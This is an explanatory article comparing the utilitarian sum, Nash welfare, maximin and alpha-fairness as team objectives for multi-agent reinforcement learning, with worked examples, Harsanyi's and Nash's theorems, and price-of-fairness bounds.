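# Utilitarian sum, Nash welfare or maximin: choosing the welfare aggregate for a team of learning agents

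## What a team objective is and how the three rules combine returns

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent may collect its own rewards, as when a delivery robot is rewarded for its parcels or a traffic-light controller for short queues at its junction. A designer who wants such agents to work as a team trains them all to increase a single quantity, the team objective. This requires a rule for combining the agents' results into one number, called the welfare aggregate. Economists call such rules "social welfare functions", and three of them recur in the work on learning agents. The utilitarian sum adds the agents' results. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them. Maximin, which many papers call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off agent's result.

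The three rules can rank a team's options differently in the same game. When they do, the choice of rule can determine whether the team leaves one member with almost nothing so that the others can have more.

### From rewards to a team objective

The usual model of such a setting is the Markov game. Littman (1994) proposed it in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because the older single-agent model could represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. That paper treated two agents with exactly opposed goals, but the framework also covers teams.

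A Markov game runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of all agents and remaining apples. Each agent chooses an action, and together these actions form the joint action. The state and joint action determine each agent's own reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A joint policy consists of all the agents' policies.

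Agent *i*'s return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_i = r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step *t* and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Some researchers drop the discount and add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. Both the game and the policies involve chance, so the same joint policy produces different returns on different runs. Most of the formulas below therefore use each agent's expected return, which is the average over many runs.

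The team objective applies a welfare aggregate to these returns. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical construction. It passes each agent's expected return through the same function, adds the results, and trains every agent to increase the total. The agents still receive separate rewards from the game.

Applying a rule to the agents' returns can give a different result from applying it to their rewards at each step and adding up the results. Suppose agent 1 earns a point at the first step and agent 2 earns a point at the second. Ignoring the discount, both returns are 1, so their product and their minimum are also 1. But one agent earns nothing at each step, so the product and the minimum of the rewards are always 0 and add up to 0. Of the three rules, only the sum gives the same result either way. A designer can therefore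 give the agents the sum step by step as an ordinary shared reward, while the product and the minimum depend on whole episodes. This complicates credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed.

### When the choice of rule matters

Many cooperative games pay all agents the same reward at every step. If each of *n* agents ends with the same return *u*, the sum is *n* times *u*, the minimum is *u*, and the product is *u* to the power *n*. All three rise with *u* when *u* is positive, so they rank the joint policies in the same order. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives this as the reason research on common-payoff teams can state its objective unambiguously. The remaining difficulty is coordination, because several joint policies may be equally good and agents that act separately have to settle on the same one. When rewards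 differ between agents, the objective is no longer settled. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* list candidates for what a joint policy should then optimise, from several kinds of equilibrium to social welfare and fairness.

A common payoff can hide an earlier choice of rule. If a programmer rewards every robot for the total number of parcels the fleet delivers, all the robots have the same payoff and the three rules rank outcomes the same way. But the programmer has already applied the utilitarian sum by adding up the robots' separate deliveries. The choice of rule matters again once we consider how each robot did individually.

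When agents have separate returns, the three rules can disagree about which outcome is best, but they don't always. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator 0. Self-interested players both defect, but mutual cooperation has the highest sum (6), product (9) and minimum (3), so a designer could use any of the three rules and aim for the same outcome.

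In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI safety risks as two-player games, the sum, Nash welfare and the minimum identify the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios across six games. The exceptions all come from Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. For example, both drivers might get 3 if they both swerve and 1 if they crash, while a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gets 4 and the other gets 2. Mutual swerving and one-sided swerving then both have a sum of 6, but mutual swerving has the higher minimum (3 against 2) and the higher Nash product (4 against 3), which the benchmark calculates after subtracting each player's worst payoff.

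The 90% figure probably understates how much the choice of rule matters for trained teams. Each of these games has two players and four outcomes. A long game with several agents has far more joint policies, so there are more ways to raise the total by lowering some agent's return.

### The formulas

Write $R_1, \dots, R_n$ for the returns of *n* agents under some joint policy. The three main aggregates are:

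$$W_{\text{sum}} = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n$$

$$W_{\text{Nash}} = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

$$W_{\text{min}} = \min(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n)$$

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) defines all three rules in terms of expected returns, for the related case of a single policy serving several stakeholders. Dividing the sum by *n* gives the average, and taking the *n*-th root of the product gives the geometric mean. Neither change affects how the rule ranks policies for a fixed team. Papers often report Nash welfare as the geometric mean because it is on the same scale as the returns.

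Taking logarithms of the product leaves its ranking alone too, and turns it into a sum:

$$\log W_{\text{Nash}} = \log R_1 + \log R_2 + \dots + \log R_n$$

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) train agents on this version in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. They call it proportional fairness, a term from telecommunications, where engineers use the same formula to share out network capacity. The name fits because Nash welfare measures changes in returns proportionally. Doubling one agent's return exactly makes up for halving another's, whether the returns are 2 and 4 or 200 and 4,000.

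Nash welfare requires positive returns. A single return of zero makes the product zero however well the other agents do, and two negative returns multiply to a positive number, so (−5, −5, 10) has a larger product than (5, 5, 5). Bargaining theory subtracts a fallback return from each agent's return, where the fallback is what the agent would get if cooperation failed. Xu and colleagues add a positive constant to every expected return before applying their fairness function.

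Under maximin, a change that helps one agent and hurts nobody may not raise the score. The returns (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 9) get the same score because they have the same minimum, although the third agent does better in the second. Mandal and Gan count this as a violation of Pareto optimality, which requires every such change to raise the score.

Leximin breaks the ties that maximin leaves between sets of returns with the same smallest value. It sorts each set from smallest to largest and compares the smallest values first. If those are equal, it compares the second-smallest, then the third, and stops at the first difference. Under leximin, (5, 5, 9) beats (5, 5, 5), and (5, 6, 6) beats both. When returns can take any real value, no formula can reproduce this ordering by assigning each set of returns a single number. A training algorithm that works by increasing a single number therefore has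 to approximate leximin.

Alpha-fairness puts these rules on one dial. It adds up a transformed version of each return:

$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log R_i$$

The formula is the plain sum at alpha = 0 and the logarithmic form of Nash welfare at alpha = 1. As alpha grows, the smallest return increasingly determines the ranking, which approaches maximin. For any finite list of policies, a large enough alpha gives the same ranking as leximin, including ties. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, compare training methods by the mean, geometric mean and minimum return, which correspond to these three settings.

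A larger alpha gives more weight to agents with low returns. One extra unit of return for agent *i* raises $W_\alpha$ by about $1/R_i^{\alpha}$. If one agent's return is 1 and another's is 10, an extra unit counts equally for both at alpha = 0. It counts ten times as much for the agent with the lower return at alpha = 1, and a hundred times as much at alpha = 2.

### One team, three best policies

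Suppose a team of three agents has exactly three joint policies available, with these returns:

| Joint policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | **168** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum, so each rule selects a different policy. Leximin also selects C, as maximin does, because the three minima are not tied.

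Moving from B to A raises the total by 4 even though agent 3's return falls from 4 to 1, because the sum reflects only the net gain. The move multiplies agent 1's return by 1.43, agent 2's by 1.67 and agent 3's by 0.25. The product of these factors is about 0.6, which is below 1, so Nash welfare falls. Xu and colleagues, in the paper on altruism, object to the sum because it doesn't account for who bears the sacrifice. They give the example of a healthy person who, by strict utilitarian arithmetic, ought to donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

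Moving from B to C takes a total of 3 points from agents 1 and 2 and gives agent 3 only 1. Maximin still ranks C higher, and would do so even if agents 1 and 2 lost 3,000 points between them, as long as neither ended below 5.

A ranks highest when alpha is below about 0.66, B when alpha is between about 0.66 and 4.4, and C when alpha is higher. Nash welfare corresponds to alpha = 1, so it favors B, but there is no mathematical reason why 1 is the correct setting for this team.

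The constant that keeps returns positive can also change which option has the higher Nash welfare. Adding 2 to every return in the table makes A and B tie on the product, since 12 × 12 × 3 and 9 × 8 × 6 both equal 432. Adding 10 puts A ahead, 4,400 to 3,808. A larger constant shrinks the proportional differences between agents, so Nash welfare behaves more like the sum. A paper's description of a Nash welfare objective is therefore incomplete without the constant or the fallback return.

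### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the experimental evidence on trained teams comes from two small video games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both games, each played by five agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees only the area around itself and earns 1 for every apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, stopping it entirely at a high enough level. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning gives no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. Each agent therefore has an incentive to stay in the field and let others clean, but if they all do this, every agent gets a return of zero.

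In Harvest, which has no river, an empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby: 5% per step with three or more neighbours, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. A spot in a dense patch refills after 20 steps on average, a spot with one remaining neighbour takes about 200, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent has an incentive to take the last few apples in a patch before another agent does.

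Economists would class Cleanup as a public goods problem, in which an individual makes a sacrifice to provide something for everyone, and Harvest as a commons problem, in which an individual gains by depleting something that everyone uses. Hughes and colleagues confirmed that both games contain these dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or to free-ride, for instance by removing their ability to clean, and then comparing the rewards of cooperators and free-riders as the number of other cooperators changed.

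Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 reward and the target loses 50, so returns can be negative, which is awkward for any rule that multiplies them.

In Cleanup, a team that specialises can score best on the sum and worst on the product and the minimum. If two agents clean for the whole episode while the other three eat 100 apples each, the sum is 300, but the product and the minimum are both 0, the lowest they can be without fines. If all five take turns instead and eat 50 apples each, losing some time walking between river and field, the sum drops to 250, but the minimum rises to 50 and the product to about 312 million. Harvest has no job as unrewarding as cleaning, and inequality there comes more from position. Kim and Sycara increase the effect of position in their four-agent versions of both games. In Harvest,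 two agents always start near the apples and two farther off, and in Cleanup two start by the waste and two by the orchard. Returns from these versions are not directly comparable with those from the five-agent games.

### The Gini index and the points in dispute

To report how unequal a team's returns are, most of these papers use the Gini index. It adds up the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of agents and divides by twice the number of agents times the total return:

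$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_{i} R_i}$$

For policy A, the returns within the three pairs of agents differ by 0, 9 and 9. These differences sum to 36 when each pair is counted in both directions. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 21 = 126, so the index is 36/126, or about 0.29. Policy B gives 12/102, about 0.12, and policy C gives 0. Hughes and colleagues report 1 minus the index and call it equality.

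The index is highest when one agent gets everything, and this maximum rises with team size, from 0.67 for three agents to 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. A value of 0.5 is therefore closer to the worst case in a small team than in a large one. The formula also assumes that no return is negative, but the fines can make returns negative. The index measures only spread, so returns of (1, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5) both score 0, and a low value is good only if the total or minimum is also reasonably high.

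Defenders of the three rules disagree about whether a team may sacrifice a member for a larger total, how much total return to give up for fairness, and how well each rule lets an agent learn which of its actions helped. They also disagree about whether a team owes its members fairness on average or in every episode. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting and Feldman, 2026) draws this distinction by separating the smallest expected return from the expected value of the smallest return. Finally, they disagree about whether each rule can be exploited by a member that misstates its returns or by a selfish partner that leaves the work to the others.

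## The case for summing returns

The best-known argument for summing individual results is a theorem about risk. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and used it to defend utilitarian ethics. Engineers who sum their agents' returns usually do so for more practical reasons, because the sum is easy to train on and gives the largest total.

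### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A joint policy is a lottery because chance affects what happens in an episode. Expected utility theory sets out axioms for ranking lotteries. One of them, independence, requires that anyone who prefers lottery X to lottery Y still prefers X when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the lottery with the higher expected utility.

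Harsanyi's premises are:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms.
- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Harsanyi later called the indifference premise the "individualism postulate", as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses a stronger version. It adds that the group must prefer a lottery that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The theorem's conclusion is that the group's ranking follows a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities:

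$$W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n$$

The stronger premise ensures that the weights can all be positive.

A small case shows why the sum appears. Suppose two agents can each end up with a utility of 0 or 1. One coin flip gives them (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Another gives them (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Each agent has an expected utility of 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent between the flips and the group must be too. The group also goes by expected utility, so it values each flip at the average of its two outcomes. If *F* is the value the group puts on an outcome, then:

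$$F(1,0) + F(0,1) = F(1,1) + F(0,0)$$

With *F*(0, 0) set to 0, the value of (1, 1) is the sum of the values of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A gain for agent 1 therefore adds the same amount whether or not agent 2 has gained. The full proof extends this reasoning to all mixtures of lotteries and shows that *F* must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

An agent that maximises its expected return satisfies the axioms by construction, with its return as its utility. A designer who rejects the sum must therefore reject one of the two premises about the group. If the designer multiplies the agents' expected returns, a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0.25, while each of those outcomes scores 0. The group then prefers the flip to either outcome for certain, which violates independence. If the designer instead multiplies the returns within each episode and averages the products, that flip scores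 0 and a flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) scores 0.5. The group then prefers the second flip, although each agent expects a return of 0.5 from either. Maximin has the same two problems. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer the coin flip to a certain outcome, since it gives each member a chance.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by 10 doesn't change how that agent ranks lotteries, but it makes the agent count ten times as much in a plain sum. Greaves accepts that the theorem therefore supports a weighted sum at most. In a companion argument intended to justify equal weights, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group. The observer's expected utility is the average across members, but calculating that average still requires measuring their utilities in a common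 unit.

Two robots' returns are not directly comparable if one earns rewards for parcels and the other for metres travelled. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study machines that act for different people and measure welfare as average utility. To make preferences comparable, they subtract a constant from each utility function and divide by a measure of its size, and they note that many such rescalings are possible. A designer who rescales returns before summing them is therefore also choosing how much weight each agent's return gets.

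### Whether the summed numbers are welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't show that the summed numbers measure welfare. They come from choices between lotteries, and how someone chooses under risk may not reflect how much good each outcome does them.

For example, suppose a person is indifferent between 25 units of welfare for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 100. The square root of welfare can then serve as this person's utility function, since the square root of 25 is 5 and the average of 0 and 10 is also 5. For two such people with equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks welfare levels of (36, 36) above (100, 0), by 12 to 10, although total welfare is lower. The theorem can therefore hold while the group gives priority to the worse off. Sen, and later John Weymark, concluded that Harsanyi hadn't defended utilitarianism in its original sense.

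Harsanyi replied that Sen's group would still maximise a sum of utilities and would merely refuse to call them welfare, which Harsanyi dismissed as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but offers a better reply on Harsanyi's behalf. If someone says that one cube is twice as big as another, they might mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that the meaning of "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. On this view, there was no exact scale for Harsanyi's utilities to match, so Harsanyi was free to propose one, and the dispute with Sen is about words.

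This reply only partly helps the designer of a learning team. If the designer accepts the premises, the best joint policy is the one with the highest weighted sum of expected returns, whatever anyone calls those returns. But the agents treat a certain return of 5 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 10 because the designer trained them to maximise expected return, so their attitude to risk isn't evidence about what is good for anyone. A designer who thinks an agent's tenth apple matters less than its first has reason to doubt the indifference premise, because it relies on that attitude to risk.

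### One reward for the whole team

The engineering argument needs no view about welfare. It rests on an identity:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i r_{i,t}\Big]$$

The sum of the agents' expected returns equals the expected return from a single team reward, which at each step is the total of the agents' rewards. This is because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and because discounting multiplies every agent's reward at step *t* by the same factor, assuming all agents share one discount factor. The team reward depends on the state and the joint action, just as an ordinary reward does, so any method designed for a single reward works without modification.

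In their work on alpha-fairness, Xu and colleagues start from heterogeneous-agent trust region learning, a method for teams with one common reward. It updates the agents one after another, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. In its idealised form, the method limits the size of each update so that the team objective never falls. It relies on advantages, which measure how much more return an action is expected to bring than following the current policy from the same state. To apply the method to the sum of separate rewards, a designer only has to add up the agents' advantages.

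Xu and colleagues had to prove the guarantee again for Nash welfare and the other fair settings. Their version gives less weight to the advantages of agents with high expected returns. These returns are measured from the start of the episode, so the algorithm has to keep track of the initial state at every later step.

Under the sum, rewards already collected don't affect which action is best now. Suppose agent 1 has 90 apples halfway through an episode, agent 2 has 10, and one more apple is available. It raises the sum by 1 whoever eats it. If the objective is instead the product of the returns in that episode, the apple adds 10 when agent 1 eats it and 90 when agent 2 does, so the agents would need to know the running totals to choose well. The sum removes that need, but credit assignment remains difficult because the agents can't tell from a shared total which of them earned it.

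### Division of labour and the price of fairness

The joint policy that maximises the sum has, by definition, the highest possible total return, so a policy chosen under any other rule can at most match it. The sum also allows agents to specialise fully, even in work that earns them nothing. In the earlier Cleanup example, the team ate 300 apples with two full-time cleaners and 250 when agents took turns cleaning. This argument is strongest when the returns count something that an outside user wants. A warehouse owner has little reason to accept fewer deliveries so that every robot makes a similar number.

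The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Xu and colleagues report that their fair algorithms beat the versions trained to maximize the sum, even on total return, in Cleanup and a version of Harvest.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how much total return a fair rule can cost. They define the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total that a group loses by following the fair rule:

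$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{largest total} - \text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{largest total}}$$

They derived upper limits for proportional fairness, which is Nash welfare, and for max-min fairness, which is maximin:

| Number of agents | Limit for Nash welfare | Limit for maximin |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | $1 - \dfrac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}$ | $1 - \dfrac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$ |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
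| 100 | 81% | 96% |

These limits assume that returns start from zero and that every agent would get the same maximum return if the team served it alone. They also assume that the set of achievable returns is convex, meaning that a team that can achieve two sets of returns can also achieve any weighted average of them, for instance by tossing a shared coin at the start of each episode. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the figures are exact worst cases under these assumptions for maximin with any number of agents, and for Nash welfare when *n* is a square number, as 4 and 100 are.

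Suppose four robots share a loading bay, and each earns 1 if it uses the bay for a whole episode. Robots 1 and 2 can use it together, but robots 3 and 4 each need it to themselves. Maximizing the sum gives robots 1 and 2 the bay throughout, for returns of (1, 1, 0, 0). Maximizing Nash welfare gives them half the time and robots 3 and 4 a quarter each. The returns are then (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the total falls by 25%, from 2 to 1.5. Maximin gives a third of the time to the pair and a third to each of the others, for a total of 1.33. In a team of 100 where ten robots can share the bay and the other 90 each need it to themselves, maximizing Nash welfare lowers the total from 10 to 1.9.

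Fairness reduces the total return this much only when some agents are much more compatible with each other than others are. If all four robots could share the bay, or if each needed it alone, the fair rules would not reduce the total at all.

Maximin can lose far more of the total return when agents' maximum returns are unequal. Suppose two robots share a machine, and using it for a full episode would earn robot 1 a return of 1,000 and robot 2 a return of 1. Maximizing the sum gives robot 1 all the machine time, for a total of 1,000. Nash welfare splits the time equally, for a total of 500.5. Maximin gives robot 2 about 99.9% of the time, so each robot earns just under 1 and the total is about 2. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), an earlier draft of the 2025 work, derives exact limits on this loss under Nash welfare and maximin when maximum returns are unequal.

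In the earlier table of three policies, choosing B over A lowers the total by 19%, and choosing C over A lowers it by 29%. Both losses are above the limits for three agents, about 18% and 25%. The example breaks two of the assumptions, because agent 3 can get at most 5 while the others can get 10, and the team can't mix policies.

### Sharing the gains afterwards

The main objection to the sum is that it selects policy A, which gives agents 1 and 2 a return of 10 each and agent 3 a return of only 1. Xu and colleagues warn that training on the sum can produce "leader-follower" dynamics, in which the team marginalises some agents to raise the total.

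Defenders of the sum reply that a team should produce as much as it can and share the gains afterwards. Under policy A, agents 1 and 2 can each give 3 to agent 3, which leaves all three with 7. Every agent then does better than under policy C, and none does worse than under policy B. When returns can move freely between agents, Nash welfare and maximin also select the largest total. The rules then differ only on the split, which must be equal under Nash welfare and maximin but does not affect the sum.

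The reply still holds if part of each transfer is lost. Under maximin, policy A with transfers beats policy C as long as more than 40% of each transfer arrives. At exactly 40%, agents 1 and 2 give 5 each, agent 3 receives 4, and everyone ends with 5, as under policy C.

Taking turns can replace a transfer. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2, and each car loses 3 if both take the motorway. The total return is highest, at 8, when the cars take different roads. If they swap roads every day, each averages 4, more than the 3 each would get by sharing the motorway.

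The reply fails when returns can't be transferred. A driver who has waited ten minutes at a junction can't get those minutes back from the drivers who went straight through. The designer could move reward from one agent's account to another's, but the driver would still have waited.

Even when a transfer is possible, training on the sum gives agents no reason to make it, because policy A scores 21 with or without the transfer. If sharing lowers the total, training on the sum discourages it. In the Cleanup example, taking turns leaves the team with 50 fewer apples. A designer who wants the gains shared has to add a separate mechanism, such as a fixed rotation of jobs or a rule for dividing the apples.

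## The case for Nash welfare

A team trained to maximize the product of its agents' returns needs no separate mechanism for sharing, because the product depends on both the size of the total and how evenly the agents divide it. The rule began as a theory of bargaining between two people, and economists later extended it to larger groups.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback. Nash measured each person's utility from that point, so the fallback counts as zero. The two may also agree on a lottery between outcomes, which makes the set of possible results convex. Four axioms then determine the agreement:

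- **Efficiency:** the two don't settle on a result if another available result is better for both.
- **Symmetry:** if the set of possible gains is the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the agreement. Nash built this into the set-up, since choices between lotteries reveal a person's utilities only up to such a rescaling.
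- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if the two would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

Only one solution satisfies all four. It maximises the product of the two gains, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the fallbacks:

$$(U_1 - d_1) \times (U_2 - d_2)$$

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the agreement with the highest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that total more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We can therefore add options until the set is symmetric, keeping every total at 2 or below. In this larger set, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) must also be the solution to the original problem.

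In Nash's own example, Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four, and they value the objects differently. In the trade with the largest product of gains, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up objects worth 8 to him and receives objects worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the total would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56. That trade ranks higher by the sum, but so would any trade that gained Bill 18 and Jack nothing.

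The trade that maximizes the sum also depends on the units. If Jack's values are all multiplied by 5, Bill gives up all five objects for the pen alone in the trade with the largest total, which leaves him 2 worse off than with no trade. The trade that maximizes the product is the same as before.

Economists have disputed the independence axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which leads to a solution that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare this solution with Nash's and note that Nash's lacks resource monotonicity, the property that better options never make anyone worse off.

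For example, suppose two agents with fallbacks of zero can get returns of (75, 75), (100, 0), (0, 100) or any mixture of these. Nash's solution is (75, 75). An upgrade to agent 1 then makes (100, 70) possible. The product rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's solution moves there and agent 2 loses 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would give both agents about 77. Maximizing the sum would also move the team to (100, 70), but maximin satisfies resource monotonicity.

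*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that criticism of the independence axiom is no longer convincing when the welfare function comes from outside, for example from a designer. Any rule that scores each outcome separately satisfies independence, because removing one outcome doesn't change the scores of the others, so the axiom in doubt is scale invariance.

### From two bargainers to a team

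Nash's solution picks one agreement from a set, but a team objective has to rank all the joint policies. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) showed how to rank alternatives for a whole society. Instead of a fallback, they assumed an "origin", an alternative that is among the worst for every individual. They set out criteria for a reasonable ranking and proved that the Nash product, measured from the origin, satisfies them.

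Mandal and Gan adapted this approach to decisions that unfold over many steps. They require Pareto optimality, anonymity (swapping the agents' labels doesn't change the score) and continuity (small changes in how a team mixes its policies cause only small changes in the score). Their fourth axiom, a stronger form of independence, requires the comparison between two policies to depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them. They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any aggregate that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies in the same order as the product.

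One of their examples shows how the other rules violate the ratio axiom. Over an eight-step episode, policy 1 gives two agents returns of (4, 4) and policy 2 gives them (6, 3). Quadrupling agent 2's rewards changes these to (4, 16) and (6, 12). Each agent's ratio between the two policies stays the same, so under the axiom the ranking should too. The table adds the sum and includes a Gini-weighted rule, which sorts the returns and here gives the lowest a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

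| Rule | Policy 1 and policy 2 before | Policy 1 and policy 2 after | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 and 9 | 20 and 18 | No |
| Gini-weighted | 4 and 3.6 | 6.4 and 7.2 | No |
| Maximin | 4 and 3 | 4 and 6 | No |
| Nash welfare | 16 and 18 | 64 and 72 | Yes |

Mandal and Gan show that Gini-weighted rules violate the ratio axiom for any unequal weights, though they can satisfy the other three axioms. Maximin violates the ratio axiom and Pareto optimality.

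### When returns have different units

The ratio axiom includes scale invariance, which is easy to prove for the product. If every return of agent 1 is multiplied by a positive number *k*, then every policy's score is multiplied by *k*, and the ranking stays the same:

$$(kR_1) \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n = k \times (R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n)$$

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who uses Nash welfare doesn't need to tune the relative sizes of the agents' rewards. They describe a delivery company whose learning system neglects some locations because others are easier to serve. When the engineers raise the rewards for deliveries to the neglected locations, the system starts to neglect different ones.

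Whether scale invariance is desirable depends on the returns. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin requires a weaker condition, that the ranking stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number, as when a group switches from dollars to cents. He also requires continuity, a preference for smaller gaps between individuals when the total is unchanged, and that individuals whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. These conditions allow the whole alpha-fairness family, including the sum. Within that family, only alpha = 1 keeps the ranking unchanged when one agent's returns are rescaled.

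The argument for alpha = 1 is therefore strongest when the agents' returns have no common unit, as when one robot is rewarded for parcels and another for metres travelled. It is weaker if both robots deliver parcels. In the earlier example of two robots sharing a machine, Nash welfare divides the machine time equally even though robot 1 could earn 1,000 with it and robot 2 only 1. If those numbers measure the same thing, scale invariance prevents a real difference between the robots from affecting the split.

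### How the product weighs gains and losses

Under Nash welfare, a change that cuts one agent's return by 10% is worthwhile only if it multiplies the product of the other agents' returns by more than 1/0.9, an increase of about 11.1%. Suppose agent 1 has a return of 10 and agent 2 has a return of 100. Taking 1 from agent 1 raises the product of their returns if agent 2 gains 12, but not if it gains 11. Under the sum, agent 2 would only need to gain more than 1, and under maximin no gain to agent 2 would be enough.

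The gain needed to offset a loss rises steeply with the size of the loss. If one agent loses 90% of its return, a teammate's return must grow tenfold to compensate. The product protects agents with low returns because losing even a few points is a large percentage loss for them. But gains to agents that are already doing well still raise the product.

Xu and colleagues, in the paper on altruism, give the corresponding condition for proportional fairness. Let $R_i^*$ be agent *i*'s return under the chosen policy and $R_i$ its return under any other policy. The chosen policy is proportionally fair if, for every alternative:

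$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i - R_i^*}{R_i^*} \leq 0$$

In other words, switching to another policy never produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

The earlier example of four robots and a loading bay satisfies this condition. Nash welfare gives the robots (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Switching to the policy with the highest sum, (1, 1, 0, 0), changes the returns by +100%, +100%, −100% and −100%, which add up to zero. Switching to maximin's equal split of one third each changes them by −33%, −33%, +33% and +33%, which also add up to zero. Any policy that leaves the bay idle for part of the episode gives a negative total.

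A policy that satisfies the inequality has the highest product. The inequality means that the ratios $R_i / R_i^*$ average at most 1. The geometric mean of these ratios can't exceed their average, so their product is at most 1.

The reverse holds only if the team can mix policies. In the earlier table, B has the highest product of the three, but switching from B to A changes the returns by +43%, +67% and −75%, a total of about +35%, so B isn't proportionally fair. If the team could mix policies, B would no longer have the highest product. Following A in a quarter of episodes and B in the rest would give expected returns of (7.75, 7, 3.25) and a product of about 176, above B's 168.

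Mandal and Gan use the inequality to show that each agent is guaranteed at least 1/*n* of what it would get under maximin. The *n* ratios add up to at most *n*, so no single ratio can exceed *n*.

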